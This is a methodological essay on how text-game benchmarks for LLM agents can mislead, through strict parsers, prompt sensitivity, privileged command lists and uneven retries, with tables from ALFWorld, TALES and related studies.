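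Opus 4.8 ranks among the ten best models in the suite with the tool, though its 5.3% without it might suggest that it was hopeless at adventure games. The size of the drop may not be the same across all of Jericho. The model's average there with the tool is 17.3%, so the matched runs probably came from games that suited it.

An action tool might also help a model in ways unrelated to format, which would make comparisons with models tested in plain text unfair. To check this, Cui and colleagues tested Opus 4.6, which didn't need the tool, with and without it. Its overall score was 60.4 without the tool and 61.2 with it, a difference smaller than the variation between its repeated runs. On Jericho, it scored 16.2 without the tool and 17.8 with it. These results suggest that the tool gives little unrelated help, but they cover only one model.

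Cui and colleagues could instead have cut each reply off after its first command. They rejected this as the kind of repair for individual models that TALES is meant to avoid, whereas they regard the tool as a standard part of an interface. The two fixes differ less than this suggests, since they gave the tool only to the models that needed it. The test on Opus 4.6 makes the comparison acceptable, and a similar test could have justified cutting the replies. The problem seems to have been temporary, because Claude Opus 5.5 plays in plain text without the tool.

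### Agents that repeat a refused command

Every agent has some commands refused, so how it responds is more revealing than the refusal itself. An agent that tries a new wording may soon find the right one, but repeating the same words will produce the same result. Cui and colleagues wrote a program that looks for such repetition in transcripts. It flags cases where an agent keeps sending exactly the same phrase after the game returns an error message, and loops where the agent repeats a series of commands word for word despite the feedback.

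The program deliberately ignores a command if the agent has changed even one word, because agents learn what a parser accepts by changing the wording. As a result, it does not flag an agent that rephrases a hopeless command twenty times.

Another program checks whether the agent refers to objects that aren't there. It replays the transcript in the game with access to the true game state, which the agent never saw, to identify whether an object never existed, no longer exists, or is in a room the agent has left. A command with this kind of error may be syntactically correct, so these errors need to be counted separately from syntax errors.

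The ten highest-scoring models in TALES average between 4.4 and 9.5 flagged failures of both kinds per game, while the median across all 76 configurations is 32. The ranking by failures closely follows the ranking by score, with a correlation of 0.87. This is partly because a model that finishes a game in ten commands has fewer chances to fail than one that reaches the limit of a hundred, so failures per command would be a fairer comparison.

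Cui and colleagues do give a rate per command for wording errors. They compared five strong models that reason before they answer with five that don't, on all 54 Jericho games. The parser returned an error for 6.9% of the reasoning models' commands and 9.7% of the others', a difference of about three over 100 commands. The reasoning models scored 16.2 on average and the others 10.0, and three wasted commands are unlikely to explain much of that gap. The two groups also contain different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of either difference.

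Both groups repeated patterns of commands in just over half of their games. Many of these patterns have nothing to do with syntax. In one run of *Zork1*, Claude 3.5 Haiku typed `pray` for 36 steps because the game kept replying that its prayers might be answered if it prayed enough. The parser accepted the command every time, so a count of refused commands would not have shown that the agent was stuck.

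An average rejection rate can also hide a serious fault. If a parser rejects 7% of an agent's commands, the agent loses a few steps when the rejections are scattered, but fails every time when they all fall on the one command that finishes the task.

### How refusals interact with the step limit

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a task needs 12 accepted commands. The agent always knows what to do next, but the parser refuses each attempt with probability 0.4. Whenever it refuses one, the agent tries again in different words, and each attempt is independent of the others. The agent succeeds if the parser accepts at least 12 of its *n* attempts, where *n* is the step limit:

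P(success) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 12 to *n*

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* attempts succeed. The agent's success rate is about 60% with a limit of 20 steps, which the *LifeMem* prompt sets, and nearly 100% with a limit of 50. Its planning is perfect in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the parser and the limit. If the parser rejected only one attempt in ten, the same agent would succeed almost every time even within 20 steps.

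Now suppose the refusals aren't independent. In 60% of games the agent gets every command form right and finishes in 12 commands. In the other 40% it gets one form wrong and repeats it until the game ends.

| Step limit | Agent that varies its wording | Agent that repeats itself |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 60% |
| 30 | 99% | 60% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 60% |

The two agents score the same at 20 steps. Their scores differ under a higher limit, because extra steps help only an agent that uses them to try something different.

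Real agents fall somewhere between repeating a refused command and changing the wording each time. Cui and colleagues gave seven models 300 steps in Jericho instead of 100 and compared the gains with how often each model had repeated itself in the easier environments. The models that repeated themselves most tended to gain least, with a rank correlation of −0.82. The sample is small, with one run per model, but the correlation is in the direction the calculation would predict. GPT-3.5 seems to repeat itself in ALFWorld. There are very few prepositions to try, so a model that varied its wording after each refusal would have found "in/on" quickly. Adding a conversion rule raised GPT-3.5's score by 23 points, which suggests that it often didn't find the right preposition by itself.

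### Whether a format failure is a real failure

Researchers disagree about how to treat such failures. Bean and colleagues consider format demands a confound, an unrelated skill that affects the score, and want benchmark makers to measure their effect. Zhu and colleagues hold that if a task states its format, the scorer should fail any answer that breaks it. Cui and colleagues consider learning what an environment accepts a basic ability of an agent. They call this rule learning, which includes adjusting to the strict requirements of a software interface and learning from error messages.

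There are good arguments both for and against counting syntax errors as failures. Most software is as strict about commands as ALFWorld, and an agent that can't produce a valid command is of little use. Learning how an unfamiliar program works is also a large part of an agent's job, and a test that removes this step doesn't measure it. But if a paper uses the score to argue that one model plans better than another, a difference that disappears when the parser accepts "in" is not evidence of better planning.

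ALFWorld is a poor test of rule learning because its error message never varies, so an agent can't learn much from it. The rule is also arbitrary, since "in/on" isn't ordinary English and knowing it doesn't help with anything else in the house. Cui and colleagues chose text games partly because natural-language commands should separate an agent's abilities from its familiarity with an interface. ALFWorld doesn't achieve that, because it rejects "put the mug in the cabinet". ScienceWorld and TextWorld come much closer. They accept similar phrases, and their error messages explain why a command failed.

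Most of the disagreement disappears once the claim is specific. GPT-3.5 with ReAct completed 40.7% of the games under the original parser and 63.7% with the conversion rule. The higher figure is better evidence of how well the model plans household chores, while the lower one is the right measure of whether it can operate this exact interface. The lower figure is also fair, because the prompt included transcripts of successful games, which must have contained the accepted form. Neither figure supports a claim about learning rules from feedback, which would require looking at what the model did after each refusal.

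The same reasoning applies to Claude Opus 4.8. The TALES prompt explicitly asked for a single phrase, so the model's imagined transcripts were real failures by Zhu and colleagues' standard. The score without the tool is the relevant one for a company that intends to feed a model's plain text into another system, while a researcher who wants to know how well the model explores and solves puzzles should use the score with the tool. Syntax is a confound for the claims about planning and reasoning that recent papers make with ALFWorld.

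### Tests to run

The cheapest test needs only the transcripts from a finished run. The tester takes every refused command and records why the parser refused it.

| Reason for the refusal | Example from ALFWorld | What the failure reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong wording | `put mug 1 in cabinet 1` when the parser requires "in/on" | syntax |
| Extra text | a valid command followed by an invented reply | output format |
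| Right wording at the wrong time | `clean cloth 1 with sinkbasin 1` while standing at the countertop | keeping track of the situation |
| Object not there | `take cloth 3 from countertop 1` when there are only two cloths | keeping track of the situation, or invention |

In most environments the error message is enough to sort the commands. In ALFWorld the tester has to replay the game up to each refusal and retrieve the admissible commands at that point. If the refused command means the same as one on the list, the wording was at fault. If nothing on the list matches, the agent was trying to do something impossible. The agent never sees the list, so this doesn't change the test. (Giving the list to the agent during the game would also prevent most errors of wording, but it would make the task much easier in other ways.)

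If many failed games contain wording errors, the next step is to rerun them without counting badly worded commands toward the step limit. Other refused commands should still count, because otherwise an agent could search a room without using any steps by trying to take things that might not be there. Rerunning the games once with the environment's usual error message and once with a message that names the problem, such as "use in/on", helps identify why the agent failed. An agent that improves with the usual message was running out of steps, while one that improves only with the clearer message was stuck on a single wording.

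The most direct test is to make the parser more tolerant, as Rozanov and Rei did. The new parser should change only the wording of a command and never supply a missing action. Turning "in" into "in/on" is fine, but opening a closed cabinet for the agent would do some of its planning. Every agent, including any version with a component removed, should play the same games under both parsers, because the apparent harm from StateAct's written thoughts came entirely from the strict parser.

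Testers should make the same comparison with an action tool, using both models that write clean commands and models that don't. If the models that already write clean commands improved, that would mean the tool does more than fix the format. If two models swap ranks when the parser becomes tolerant or the tool is available, their original order can't support a claim about which one plans better.

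## Testing whether the score depends on the prompt

A model that words every command correctly may still get its score because of the prompt. Many prompts contain worked examples, which are complete solutions to other games that the model reads before starting its own. If an example closely resembles the test game, the model can succeed by repeating the solution with different objects. A tester can measure this by changing the prompt while keeping the games the same. Researchers use the term "prompt sensitivity" for the resulting change in score.

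### The prompts behind ReAct's 71%

In *ReAct*, the model writes its reasoning as thoughts between its commands. A thought is a line starting with `think:` that gets the reply "OK." and changes nothing in the game. The model uses thoughts to break the goal into steps, track finished steps, and guess where an object is.

The prompt contains two worked examples of the same task type as the test game. For a game about heating a mug, it includes two complete games about heating something, with thoughts that spell out the order of the steps. The harness selects the examples by task type, so the model doesn't have to identify the type itself.

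The researchers wrote thoughts for three training games of each type and made six prompts, one from each ordered pair of the three. The 71% is the best prompt's score. The mean was 57% and the worst was 48%, so changing which two examples the model saw, or their order, moved the score by up to 23 points.

Chance alone would rarely produce such a wide range. With 134 games and a true success rate of 57%, the standard error is:

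√(0.57 × 0.43 / 134) ≈ 4.3 percentage points

With that much error, the best and worst of six equally good prompts would differ by about 11 points on average, and by less when all six are tested on the same games, as they were here. Even then, the best of the six would score about 5 points above the mean by luck, which is a good reason to quote 57%.

The best score without thoughts was 45%. Thoughts raised the score with all six prompts, not just the best one, by 33% to 90% in relative terms. Limiting the thoughts to the current goal and the current step lowered the mean to 48%. These scores are for Google's PaLM-540B, while GPT-3 scored 78.4% with the same method, according to *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024).

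### Changing the thoughts and the examples

Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, tested which parts of ReAct's prompt its scores depend on. They kept the games and changed the worked examples. They ran GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Instruct on all 134 games. To save money, they ran Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and two versions of GPT-4 on only 60, ten of each type.

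Bhambri and colleagues changed the thoughts in several ways. One version moved all of an example's thoughts to its beginning, and another also replaced names such as "apple" with "the object". As a placebo, they replaced every thought with advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. Other versions reversed the order of the sentences within each thought, or replaced the thoughts with two failed commands, with or without an explanation of each failure.

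Bhambri and colleagues also changed the example games. They replaced 36 names of objects and places with synonyms in the examples only, so the model might read about a "refrigerator" and then play a game with a "fridge". They tried examples with a different destination and pointless repeated moves, and examples that went straight to the object without searching. They also took one or both examples from another task type, or gave six examples, one of each type.

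| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReAct | 27.6% | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
| No thoughts | 34.3% | 44.0% | 70.0% | 43.3% |
| Thoughts moved to the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Same, without specific names | 41.0% | 50.7% | 26.6% | 46.6% |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
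| Sentences in thoughts reversed | 28.3% | 42.5% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Failed commands, no explanation | 43.3% | 47.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| Failed commands, explained | 41.6% | 44.7% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Synonyms | 1.6% | 47.6% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| Other destination, repeated moves | 30.0% | 42.5% | 20.0% | 46.6% |
| Shortest solutions | 20.1% | 39.5% | 53.3% | 43.3% |
| Six examples, one of each type | 32.0% | too long | 23.3% | 50.0% |
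| One example from another type | 28.3% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 60.0% |
| Both examples from another type | 1.6% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 6.6% |

When both examples came from another type of task, every model's success rate fell sharply. Claude Opus went from solving 34 of its 60 games to solving 4, and GPT-3.5-Instruct from 68 of 134 to 7. Bhambri and colleagues concluded that the thoughts had little influence on success. In their view, the models were retrieving and adapting a similar solution from the prompt, and the scores were not evidence that the models could reason.

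### What the small samples allow

With 60 games, a score of 56.6% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 69%, so the fall to 6.6% is far too large to be chance. But Bhambri and colleagues also describe Claude Opus as severely affected by the synonyms and the changed destinations, and those drops of four and six games could be chance. The intervals printed in their paper don't resolve this, because they match a sample of 100 games, not 60 or 134. The score for GPT-3.5-Instruct with the standard prompt differs by six points between the final paper and its first version, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*.

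Thoughts had a clear effect on only one of the four models in the table, GPT-4, which did much worse with them. The differences for the other three could be chance. The claim that the content of the thoughts hardly matters doesn't fit the table either. Claude Opus lost 16 games when placebos replaced its thoughts. GPT-4 more than doubled its score when failed commands replaced its thoughts, though that prompt resembles the one without thoughts, on which it did best.

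Bhambri and colleagues chose not to use a more tolerant parser, so some of GPT-4's failures with thoughts may have been errors of wording. In one failed run they print, an agent tries to put a pencil on several shelves and writes that the pencil "is not being accepted in any of the locations". That would fit a `put` command that kept failing, but the printed version leaves out the commands. Running GPT-4 again with a tolerant parser would show whether thoughts had harmed its planning or only its syntax.

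Small differences in setup can greatly change these scores. ReAct with GPT-3.5 scored 27.6% in tests by Bhambri and colleagues and 63.7% in tests by Rozanov and Rei, who used a different version of the model, corrected minor errors in the examples, and avoided the parser fault.

### Whether the collapse shows a lack of reasoning

ReAct's worked examples show the model the command syntax as well as the order of the steps. The prompt has no separate list of commands, so when Bhambri and colleagues replaced both examples, they usually removed a command that the model needed.

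| Test task | Type of both examples | Needed command missing from the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | Examine in light | `put` |
| Examine in light | Clean and place | `use`, to switch on the lamp |
| Clean and place | Cool and place | `clean` |
| Heat and place | Pick and place | `heat` |
| Cool and place | Pick two and place | `cool` |
| Pick two and place | Heat and place | none |

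A model that needs to wash a cloth after reading two examples about cooling could guess `clean cloth 1 with sinkbasin 1` by analogy. But it might just as easily try `wash cloth 1` or look for a faucet, and the game would return only "Nothing happens." So in five of the six task types, the score could have collapsed because the examples didn't show the model the command syntax it needed.

The results with only one example replaced fit this explanation. The remaining example still shows the right command, and three of the four models scored about as well as before or only slightly worse. The fourth, GPT-3.5-Instruct, fell from 50.7% to 17.9%. But these results also fit Bhambri and colleagues' explanation, because the remaining example closely matches the test game. To separate the two explanations, a tester could take both examples from another type and add a list of commands. If the scores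 recovered, the missing commands caused the drop, but if they stayed low, the models needed similar examples.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They gave GPT-3.5-Instruct pick-and-place examples before games that required it to place two objects. The examples contained every command it needed, yet its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. The model also had to discover that it could carry only one object at a time, and the standard test set has just 17 of these games. Even so, this is the best evidence that the model was following the example instead of working toward the goal.

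The experiment shows how the model handled a misleading prompt, but it doesn't show that the model was incapable of reasoning. A model may treat two similar examples as a pattern to continue, even if it could have solved the task from a plain instruction. Similarly, a model that completes 71% of the games when the prompt lays out the steps has not shown that it could work out those steps itself.

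The models also needed different prompts to produce valid commands. Claude models scored 0% on the standard prompt until Bhambri and colleagues added an instruction to give one action at a time without extra text. When they gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the same instruction, its score fell to 1%. The instruction also offered "pick up apple" as a correct action, although ALFWorld's command for that is `take`. This mistake may have contributed to the drop, which they took as a sign of how brittle prompts are. GPT-4o scored 0% with every prompt because it wrote justifications before its commands. Someone has to read the transcripts to tell whether a score of zero reflects poor planning or invalid commands.

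### Whether newer models are less sensitive

All the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier. Many current tests, including TALES, use no worked examples in the prompt. A ReAct-style prompt in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) instead describes the thought-and-action format and lists the available actions at every step. That prompt removes the dependence on similar examples but gives the agent a different kind of help.

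Rozanov and Rei tested five newer open models on ALFWorld with eight prompt formats. The formats combined thoughts, reminders of the goal, and notes on the agent's location and what it was holding.

| Model | Commands only | With thoughts (ReAct) | Lowest and highest of eight formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 10% | 10% and 60% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 29% | 44% | 9% and 53% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 41% | 71% | 40% and 76% |
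| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | 75% | 66% and 80% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87% | 89% | 76% and 91% |

The two strongest models varied by about 15 points and the other three by 36 to 50. These formats change more than the prompt's wording, since a reminder of the goal may help an agent that would otherwise forget it. But layout alone can also change the score. When Rozanov and Rei put the same notes into JSON, a structured data format, StateAct's score with GPT-3.5 fell from 77.0% to 58.5%. ReAct's barely changed, from 63.7% to 63.0%, so StateAct scored higher than ReAct without JSON and lower with it.

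Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that models become less sensitive to changes in the prompt as they master a task. They gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from judging the tone of film reviews to graduate-level science. Each question appeared in 24 settings, which combined two wordings, two different numbers of worked examples, three levels of random noise in the text, and two temperatures (temperature controls how much a model's output varies). They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer in all 24 settings.

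Across models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On the film reviews, models were right 95% to 97% of the time and gave the same answer in every setting on 81% to 94% of the questions. Some agreement is inevitable at that level of accuracy. But if a model's errors fell at random across settings, one with 97% accuracy would get all 24 right on only about half the questions:

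0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.48

The models clearly did better than that, but this is easy to do because real errors tend to cluster on the hardest questions. Accuracy also doesn't fully explain robustness. Two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were almost equally accurate on a reading test, but the larger one was robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. A model can also be consistently wrong. In older results that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reanalyzed, a small Llama model answered only 4% of a set of finance questions correctly but had the highest robustness score of the 14 models.

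Their experiments did not include agents, which have many more chances to go wrong. Suppose a new wording raises the chance of a fatal mistake from 1% to 3% per command. Over 12 commands, the success rate would fall from 89% to 69%. The effect would usually be smaller because real agents can often recover from mistakes. Still, a model that is robust to rewording on single questions may be sensitive to it over a whole game.

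Some of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On a multiple-choice science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under a common automatic method, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. The rankings of four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

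On a mathematics benchmark, scores were just as stable when an automatic scorer that recognized equivalent expressions replaced the judge. Individual answers can still change with the prompt while the average stays steady. When people checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, all 12 templates gave the same result, right or wrong, on only 73% of the questions.

ALFWorld's final check looks at the state of the game instead of the wording of an answer, so it doesn't have this problem. But its strict parser can cause the same problem during the game if a new prompt leads an agent to word its commands differently.

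### Rewording household instructions

The standard ALFWorld games generate their goals from templates. ALFRED, the visual benchmark behind them, uses instructions that crowd workers wrote after watching demonstrations. In *Revisiting ALFRED*, Jang (2025) used OpenAI's o1-preview to compare these instructions with the demonstrations. The model flagged errors in about half of the 1,641 validation instructions, such as "potato" written for an egg. The count is probably too high for agents that can see, because the model also flagged details that a text-only planner cannot check, such as the color of a knife's handle.

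Jang then had o1-preview write one corrected instruction for each demonstration and several variations of it, and people checked what it wrote. The variations changed the verbs, changed the names of objects and places, added background information, or translated the request into Korean. Four models each wrote a complete plan from the instruction, without seeing the room, and a simulator carried it out.

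| Instruction | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 58.7% | 75.2% | 69.7% | 61.4% |
| Different verbs | 54.1% | 71.5% | 66.9% | 56.9% |
| Different nouns | 50.4% | 69.7% | 70.6% | 54.1% |
| Korean | 48.6% | 59.6% | 69.7% | 51.4% |
| Indirect request with background | 39.4% | 58.7% | 57.8% | 58.7% |
| Same, background removed | 11.9% | 19.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |

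Changing the verbs lowered each model's score by 3 to 5 points, or roughly four to six tasks, since Jang used only about half of the 251 corrected instructions for familiar rooms. Changing the nouns had a larger effect on three of the models but not on o1-preview, which also did equally well in Korean. GPT-4o's lead over o1-preview disappeared when the nouns changed, so a ranking based on a single wording would have been misleading.

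Jang doesn't report success rates on the original instructions, so the table can't show how much the corrections helped. A separate analysis of failures suggests that they did help, since misleading instructions caused 27% of failures with the original wording and none with the corrected wording.

The row with the background removed is not a fair test of sensitivity to wording, because removing the background can also remove information the task requires. In one of Jang's examples, the request is to put the cloth in its "usual spot", and only the background explains that the household keeps cloths in the bathtub basin.

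### How to run a prompt test

A fair rewording gives the agent the same goal and the same information about how the game works. Someone who reads only the new prompt should still be able to complete the task.

| Change | Does it preserve the task? |
|---|---|
| Rewording the general instructions | Yes, if every rule and command stays the same |
| Using other worked examples of the same type, or changing their order | Yes |
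| Changing the layout, for example to JSON | Yes, but check the transcripts for formatting errors |
| Using synonyms in the goal | Only if each still points to the same object in the game |
| Using examples from another task type | Only if the prompt still shows every command needed |
| Removing the thoughts | Yes, but it tests a different method, so report it separately |
| Removing background that the goal relies on | No |

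Automatically reworded prompts need a human check. The synonym prompt in the appendix to the study by Bhambri and colleagues contains the command `oballpointpen refrigerator 1`, apparently because a program replaced "pen" with "ballpointpen" inside the word "open". If the experiments used that text, the invalid command could explain part of the drop in scores with synonyms.

Prompt examples can also go out of date. Rozanov and Rei report that ALFWorld's December 2024 release replaced `put <object> in/on <place>` with `move <object> to <place>`, which would explain why published prompts use different commands. ReAct's original examples therefore show the agent the wrong command for newer releases unless the harness translates it.

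Twelve prompts are a reasonable target. Hua and colleagues found that 12 templates gave nearly the same spread and ranking stability as more than 100 on the science test, though this may not hold as well for agents. Running 12 prompts on ALFWorld takes 1,608 games per model. Rozanov and Rei paid about $8 for one run of the test set with GPT-3.5, so 12 runs would have cost them about $100. Six prompts, as in *ReAct*, are still far better than one. Testers should write and debug the prompts on training games and report every prompt they ran on the test games.

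The tester should report the mean, lowest and highest scores, and the numbers of prompts and games. For *ReAct* that would be "57% on average, 48% to 71% over six prompts, 134 games each". When comparing two models, the tester should use the same prompts for both and report how many prompts each model scored higher on. If a model needs an extra instruction to produce valid commands, the tester should disclose the instruction and try it on the other models too.

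The spread in total scores can hide changes in individual games. If an agent completes 67 of the 134 games with each of two prompts, they may be the same 67 games or a completely different 67, and only the first result would suggest that its success doesn't depend on the prompt. *POSIX* (2024) makes a similar point about questions, where accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from a model that gives a different wrong answer each time. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) measures how often a model's answer changes when the question is reworded, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. For an agent, the simplest equivalent is to count the games it completes with every prompt and the games it completes with at least one.

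## Recording the help and the number of steps the agent was given

Two papers can report "ALFWorld" scores from quite different tests. One agent may choose from a list of valid commands and have 100 steps to finish, while another has to work out the commands itself and has 20 steps. Before comparing two scores, a reader needs to know what information each agent received, how many commands it could issue, and how many times it could start again.

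### Published ALFWorld setups

*Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) trained a small model on corrections from a stronger one and allowed 30 commands per game. *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) had a model propose several commands at each step and sent the game only the one it gave the highest probability. *Multi²* (Park and Kwon, 2026) split the agent into a planner that sets subgoals and an executor that types commands. The table lists these tests with some discussed earlier. A dash marks a setting to confirm from the code before comparing scores.

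| Test | Admissible commands | Other help with commands and rules | Step limit | Games | Attempts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, main test | not shown | none, but the agent can type `help` | 100 | 12 | one in each of five runs |
| Cui and colleagues, training experiment | shown in one version | text of `help` shown in another version | 50 | 12 | – |
| *LifeMem* | – | command forms, solved games and written advice | 20 | 134 | – |
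| Choudhury and Sodhi | – | general instructions | 30 | 134 | one |
| Wang and colleagues | – | – | – | 134, or 30 in one comparison | one, with 5 or 10 candidates per command |
| Park and Kwon | – | solved examples for some agents | – | – | one, or six for one method |
| Bhambri and colleagues | not shown | two solved games | – | 134, or 60 for costly models | – |
| Li and colleagues | required for the first command of each decision | – | 72, in nine decisions | five of the six task types | – |

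The dash for Choudhury and Sodhi matters most. Their teacher model reads a log that lists the allowed commands at every step. If the small model's prompt also contained that list, the model achieved its 91.8% success rate by choosing commands rather than composing them.

The number of games limits the precision of a score. At a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points for 134 games, 6 for 60, 9 for 30 and 14 for 12. Playing the same 12 games five times, as Cui and colleagues do, averages out luck within each game, but the result still depends on which 12 games the software's default seed selects.

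The percentages in a paper can sometimes show how many games it used. Choudhury and Sodhi give 134 games in their text and 136 above their results. Their 91.8% matches 123 games out of 134, but no whole number of games out of 136 rounds to it. In one column of results from Park and Kwon, 6.72% for one method matches 9 games out of 134, and 37.14% for another matches 52 out of 140, so the two methods probably didn't play the same set.

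### Privileged information and discoverable knowledge

Cui and colleagues call information privileged if an agent cannot get it inside the game. Their main example is the list of admissible commands, since nothing the agent types will print it. They use "domain information" for facts that an agent could discover by acting. These include command templates, which `help` prints, and rules such as "You can only cook meals in the kitchen", which an agent can learn from a failed attempt.

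The TALES prompt includes neither the templates nor a list of valid commands, but the difference between them still matters for scores from other harnesses. An agent that starts with the templates skips some exploration and then plays the same game as other agents, whereas a fresh list of valid commands at every step changes the agent's interface for the whole game.

Choudhury and Sodhi use "privileged" more broadly, for anything hidden from the agent during the test, including the locations of objects that it could find by searching. Only the teacher saw this information, and only during training. The teacher had to use it without giving it away, for example by suggesting that mugs are often on shelves instead of naming the right shelf. Students completed 73% of the games when their teacher used the information sparingly, 91% when it used the information moderately, and 5% when it relied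 on it heavily. In the last case, the students learned to imitate choices that made sense only to someone who already knew where the objects were. A paper should therefore state when the help was available as well as what it contained.

### From composing a command to choosing one

In the bathroom episode described earlier, the agent has to wash a cloth at a sink basin. If it isn't given a list of available commands, it must produce the exact command `clean cloth 1 with sinkbasin 1` without being told that the game has a cleaning command, and it must keep track of whether it is at the basin. If it is given a list, the full command appears there once the agent reaches the basin, and the agent only has to pick it out.

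The list also reveals information about the state of the game. If the agent is still at the countertop, the cleaning command is missing, which shows that it needs to move. While the agent holds the cloth, the list contains no `take` commands, so the agent doesn't have to discover that it can carry only one object. An agent that copies from the list will never see "Nothing happens."

An agent given the list of valid commands still has to search and put the steps in order, because the list doesn't show where an unseen cloth is or which command leads toward the goal. A high score with the list can be evidence of those skills, but not of the ability to operate the interface. The score also needs a baseline from an agent that picks from the list at random, since such an agent earned 0.63 on one ScienceWorld task.

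### How much the help adds

Cui and colleagues measured how such help affects performance on TextWorld's ten cooking games. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, without training it on the games, and gave it the kinds of help that other projects put in their prompts.

| Help in the prompt | Project that gives this help | TextWorld score |
|---|---|---|
| None | TALES | 18% |
| Templates and rules | BALROG, a suite of games for testing models | 28% |
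| Templates and rules | Intelligent Go-Explore, an exploration method | 28% |
| Templates | AgentBoard | 32% |
| Admissible commands | verl-agent, the training software from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization* | 39% |

The list of admissible commands more than doubled the score. Templates alone nearly doubled it, even though the minimal prompt suggests typing `help`, which would have shown them to the agent. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the model information that it otherwise fails to look up or to learn from. The scores with rules are slightly lower than the score with templates alone, but that difference means little with only ten games.

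In a second experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on four environments, leaving out Jericho as too hard. They trained one version with the admissible commands in its prompt, another with the text of `help`, and a third with neither. Each result is an average over three training runs.

| Environment | With admissible commands | With the text of `help` |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | large improvement | improvement |
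| TextWorldExpress | large improvement | no change |
| TextWorld | no similar improvement | improvement |
| ScienceWorld | worse | improvement |

Cui and colleagues write that such information can inflate the success rate "by up to 60%". They compare against the same model after the same training without the information, so the figure does not measure the gain from training itself. The 60% could mean percentage points or a relative increase. A baseline of 30% would rise to 90% in the first case and 48% in the second. They describe the differences on ALFWorld and TextWorldExpress as "extremely large", which fits percentage points better, but anyone quoting the figure should check it against the training curves.

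The list probably failed to help in TextWorld and ScienceWorld because both games contain valid commands that make the task impossible to finish, and nothing in the list distinguishes these from other commands. ScienceWorld's list can also grow so long that it fills the prompt with useless options, and training with it took about 54 hours, compared with 22 for the other versions. ALFWorld has no commands that make the task impossible, so the list is especially useful there. The untrained model did benefit from the list in TextWorld, so the value of the same help can change with training.

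### How help narrows the gap between models

Suppose two models both choose the right steps in 90% of games, but one words its commands correctly in 95% of games and the other in only 50%. If the two kinds of error are independent, the models will complete about 86% and 45% of the games. Giving both models a list of valid commands removes the wording errors, which were the only difference between them, so both then score 90%.

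Cui and colleagues argue that privileged information hides differences between models in this way. Their experiments with added help used only one model, so they show that help inflates scores but not that it narrows the gaps between models. *LifeMem* provides evidence that a different kind of help does narrow them. It retrieves up to four similar solved tasks from a memory of past attempts and adds general advice that GPT-4.1, a stronger model than GPT-4o mini, wrote from those attempts. The table gives average success on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld.

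| Model | ReAct without memory | With LifeMem | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 46% | 35 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28% | 56% | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 39% | 55% | 16 |

With memory, the gap between GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek fell from 28 points to 9, and Qwen drew level with DeepSeek. No model was near 100%, so a ceiling effect can't explain the smaller gaps. Someone who saw only the scores with memory would conclude that the three models were fairly similar at these tasks, although they differ greatly when they work without solved examples.

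Help can lower a score. DeepSeek's success rate on web browsing tasks fell from 48% to 34% when it used the same memory system.

### Retries

In the Reflexion method, an agent that fails a game writes a note about its mistakes and tries the same game again. Park and Kwon gave Reflexion six attempts at each game and counted the game as completed if any attempt succeeded. They gave the other methods one attempt and put all the results in the same table. They disclose the difference and follow Reflexion's usual procedure, but readers still can't tell from the results whether the written notes help.

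With the small model Qwen2.5-3B, ReAct completed 6.7% of the ALFWorld games that resembled the training tasks, and Reflexion completed 37.1%. If ReAct had also had six independent attempts, and every game were equally hard, it would have completed:

1 − (1 − 0.067)⁶ ≈ 34%

On less familiar tasks, the same calculation raises ReAct's 5.2% to 27%, slightly above Reflexion's 25.4%. These estimates overstate ReAct's gain from retries, since games differ in difficulty and a retry rarely helps on a game the agent almost never completes. Even so, the extra attempts could account for most of Reflexion's apparent advantage. A fair test would give ReAct six attempts on the same games, without the notes.

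Sampling several candidate commands is less obviously retrying, because the game receives only one of them. Wang and colleagues raised the ALFWorld success rate of CodeLlama-34B from 18.7% to 25.2% by choosing from ten candidates at each step. The agent got no extra steps, but it needed ten times as many model outputs. A paper that reports only the step limit would leave out this extra computation.

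Some games also have commands that work as retries, such as undoing a move, restoring a saved position or resetting the game. A tester should record which of these the harness allows.

### The effect of the step limit

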